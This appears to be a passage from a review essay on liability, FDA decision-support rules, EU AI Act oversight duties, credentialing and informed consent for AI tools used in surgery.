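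Regulators have not evaluated or authorised general-purpose chatbots as clinical decision aids. Hashimoto and colleagues call chatbots' output unreliable and potentially dangerous for that purpose. A surgeon who follows a chatbot's advice on a drug dose would struggle to argue that anyone had approved the tool for the task.

### Whom surgeons and the public hold responsible

Surgeons seem to accept responsibility for decisions made with AI. For *Surgeons' perspectives on liability for the use of artificial intelligence*, Duffourc, Møllebæk and colleagues (2025) held six online focus groups with 18 surgeons, 11 from the European Union and seven from the United States, who discussed invented cases involving a bowel operation. The surgeons accepted this responsibility, thought AI might change the standard of care, and doubted that manufacturers would be held liable. Because the researchers recruited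 through personal and professional networks, the study shows how some surgeons reason but can't establish how widely their views are shared.

Surgeons who accept responsibility may still want others to share it. In *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, a survey of surgeons and medical students in Ireland, most respondents in every group thought several parties should share responsibility for complications involving AI. Among surgical trainees, 71.1% were moderately to extremely concerned about liability, whereas 64.3% of consultants were slightly concerned or not concerned at all.

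Leivaditis and colleagues cite a survey that asked the American public and physicians whom they would hold responsible for an error in care involving AI:

| Held responsible | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The company that sold the AI | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| The healthcare organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Both columns add up to more than 100%, so some respondents blamed more than one party. The 2021 survey covered medicine in general. It measured opinion and cannot predict verdicts. But jurors come from the public, and the public was more likely than physicians to blame the physician and less likely to blame the company.

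### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots had to control an aircraft whose condition they misunderstood. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had helped create the situation.

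Final authority could leave surgeons blamed for software faults they had little chance of catching. A surgeon usually cannot judge whether the training data were sound, as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge, or see that an aid is failing across the hospital. During an operation, the surgeon may have only seconds to notice that the software has drawn an outline wrongly. If the patient is harmed, the hospital and the developer can point out that the surgeon was free to ignore the software. A developer that expects surgeons to take the blame also has less reason to fix the fault.

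McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025) describes a JAMA Health Forum brief warning that the way hospitals are introducing AI could worsen physicians' burnout and make errors harder to prevent. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* adds that physicians are increasingly expected to use AI to minimise errors, though suitable laws are not yet in place.

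Leivaditis and colleagues answer the objection by separating the duties a surgeon cannot hand over from those of others. The surgeon must decide whether the advice applies to the patient, recognise unsafe advice, explain the decision, and accept or reject the recommendation. Developers are responsible for design, testing, warnings and updates. Hospitals are responsible for choosing the tool, testing it locally, training staff and monitoring results. Regulators are responsible for authorisation and surveillance. Under this division, surgeons could not excuse poor judgement by saying "the AI told me to", but they would not become a "liability sink" for failures that nobody in theatre could control.

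This division of blame is fair because it follows what each party could have prevented. However, it is an ethical proposal, and an injured patient or accused surgeon still has to prove where the fault lay. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026) argues that reviewers will need to establish on what basis a system produced its output, from which source, and when. If the hospital kept no record of the software version, the inputs and the output, the surgeon may be unable to show that the software failed.

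Product liability law may make claims against developers easier in Europe. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Which decision aids the FDA regulates as devices

American law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it falls under an exemption. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision aids that meet four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are law:

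1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

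Software must meet all four criteria to fall outside the device rules. Software that analyses images, such as an AI overlay or a CT analysis tool, fails the first, however well its output is explained. A calculator that uses a patient's age, diagnosis and blood results may meet all four.

Risk calculators have trouble meeting the third criterion because the FDA considers a single specific output to be more than support. Under its 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning.

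To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients it may not suit. The output should also include a notice of any missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations are close to what the Florida surgeons asked for, and they do not require an interpretable model.

A language model can meet the criterion too if it lets the professional sufficiently review the basis of its advice, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online meeting in March. That may be difficult, since a model's written reasons can omit what influenced its answer.

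### How the FDA treats time-critical decisions

Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It therefore remains a device, however well it explains its advice. The FDA's examples include alarms for sepsis or stroke, and software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury. Another is software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during an operation or hospital stay, to guide an immediate escalation of care.

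The 2022 guidance placed this restriction under the third criterion. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, moving it to the fourth did not change the overall approach to time-critical decisions. Covington also notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

At the March meeting, an FDA official said that software is not a device merely because it is used in acute care. Software that predicts harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion either, although the guidance treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event in that period as a device.

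This leaves the status of calculators for emergency surgery uncertain. Many emergency patients wait hours for theatre, which would usually leave time to check a calculator's inputs, but a patient who is bleeding heavily may have only minutes. Because the criteria concern the software's intended use, a calculator marketed for planning could fall outside the device rules even if a surgeon uses it minutes before an incision.

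The FDA justifies its position partly by stating that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, a claim for which it cites a single 2004 conference paper. The countdown experiment with pathologists supports that claim only in part. The rule is still reasonable without it, because a surgeon who has no time to review the basis of a recommendation cannot catch an error in it.

The FDA assumes that clinicians in urgent situations may be unable to check the software, but courts in malpractice cases have expected doctors to verify critical information. A surgeon could argue that the "similar circumstances" in the malpractice standard include the lack of time. FDA authorisation for urgent use would support the surgeon's decision to rely on the software, but it would not decide the case.

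### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by regulating how developers design AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act's high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Under Article 26, hospitals and other organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

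The knee study showed that awareness alone is weak protection, and a right to override does not help a surgeon who has not noticed the error. Developers could give better evidence that oversight works by showing surgeons deliberately wrong outputs and counting how many they reject, but the Act does not require such a test.

None of these duties yet applies to surgical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the old and new dates:

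| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The date for medical devices is therefore 2 August 2028, which the law firm CMS confirms. Surgical reviews that give 2026 or 2027 are out of date. The December 2027 date could still apply to software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, because the Act lists emergency triage as a standalone use.

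COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards and official guidelines were unfinished. In the meantime, the EU's medical device law still applies to surgical AI.

### Credentials for particular tools

Hospitals already decide which procedures each surgeon may perform, a process called *credentialing*. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest also credentialing surgeons to use particular AI tools. Surgeons learn a new instrument mainly through hands-on practice, but using an AI tool safely depends on knowing its limits, interpreting its output and recognising when to override it. Since surgeons cannot fully examine many of these models, training would focus on each tool's known failures and proper uses. Hospitals could look to specialty societies for standards.

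Hashimoto and colleagues think that if a surgeon used an AI tool without the required certificate and did not tell the patient, a court could treat this as a failure of informed consent, even if the operation met the standard of care.

Nobody has shown that such certificates reduce errors, and general training in AI did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. Certificates could create gaps in emergency cover, for example if the only consultant on call at night had no certificate for the hospital's overlay. The hospital would have to train everyone on the rota or switch the overlay off for uncertified surgeons.

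Hashimoto and colleagues therefore also want safeguards in the tools and the hospital. Software developed for Crohn's disease, for instance, should guard against use in patients with ulcerative colitis, a similar but distinct bowel disease. They also propose staff to monitor how clinicians use AI on the wards, much as hospital pharmacists monitor drugs. Many smaller hospitals could not afford their own oversight system and would need help from specialty societies, insurers or larger health systems.

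### What patients should be told

To obtain informed consent, a surgeon has to explain the operation, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues would also have the surgeon explain what the AI does, how it might fail, how the surgeon checks it, what training the surgeon has had, and how care might differ without it. A patient who accepts a properly explained risk cannot automatically claim malpractice if it occurs, but consent does not excuse careless treatment.

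Explaining all this for every piece of software would obscure the important points. Leivaditis and colleagues would match the explanation to the AI's influence on the decision. Software that sharpens a scan in the background may need no separate discussion, but a model that changes the recommended operation does. They cite a survey of 1,000 people who considered information about AI more important when the AI had contributed to the physician's diagnosis.

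Patients may also want to know that someone has questioned the AI's advice. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81.1% of 524 respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI for diagnosis without questioning its results.

De Simone and colleagues list consent under urgent conditions among the unresolved problems of AI in emergency surgery. The surgeon treating the 76-year-old man with the infected gallbladder could cover the main points in under a minute by telling him that a computer program estimated his risk of death at 9%, that the program had no information about his heart failure, and that the surgeon believes the real risk is higher.

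If a patient is unconscious and delay would be dangerous, the law in many countries lets the surgeon operate without consent. The surgeon can still tell the patient or family afterwards if an AI aid materially changed the treatment.
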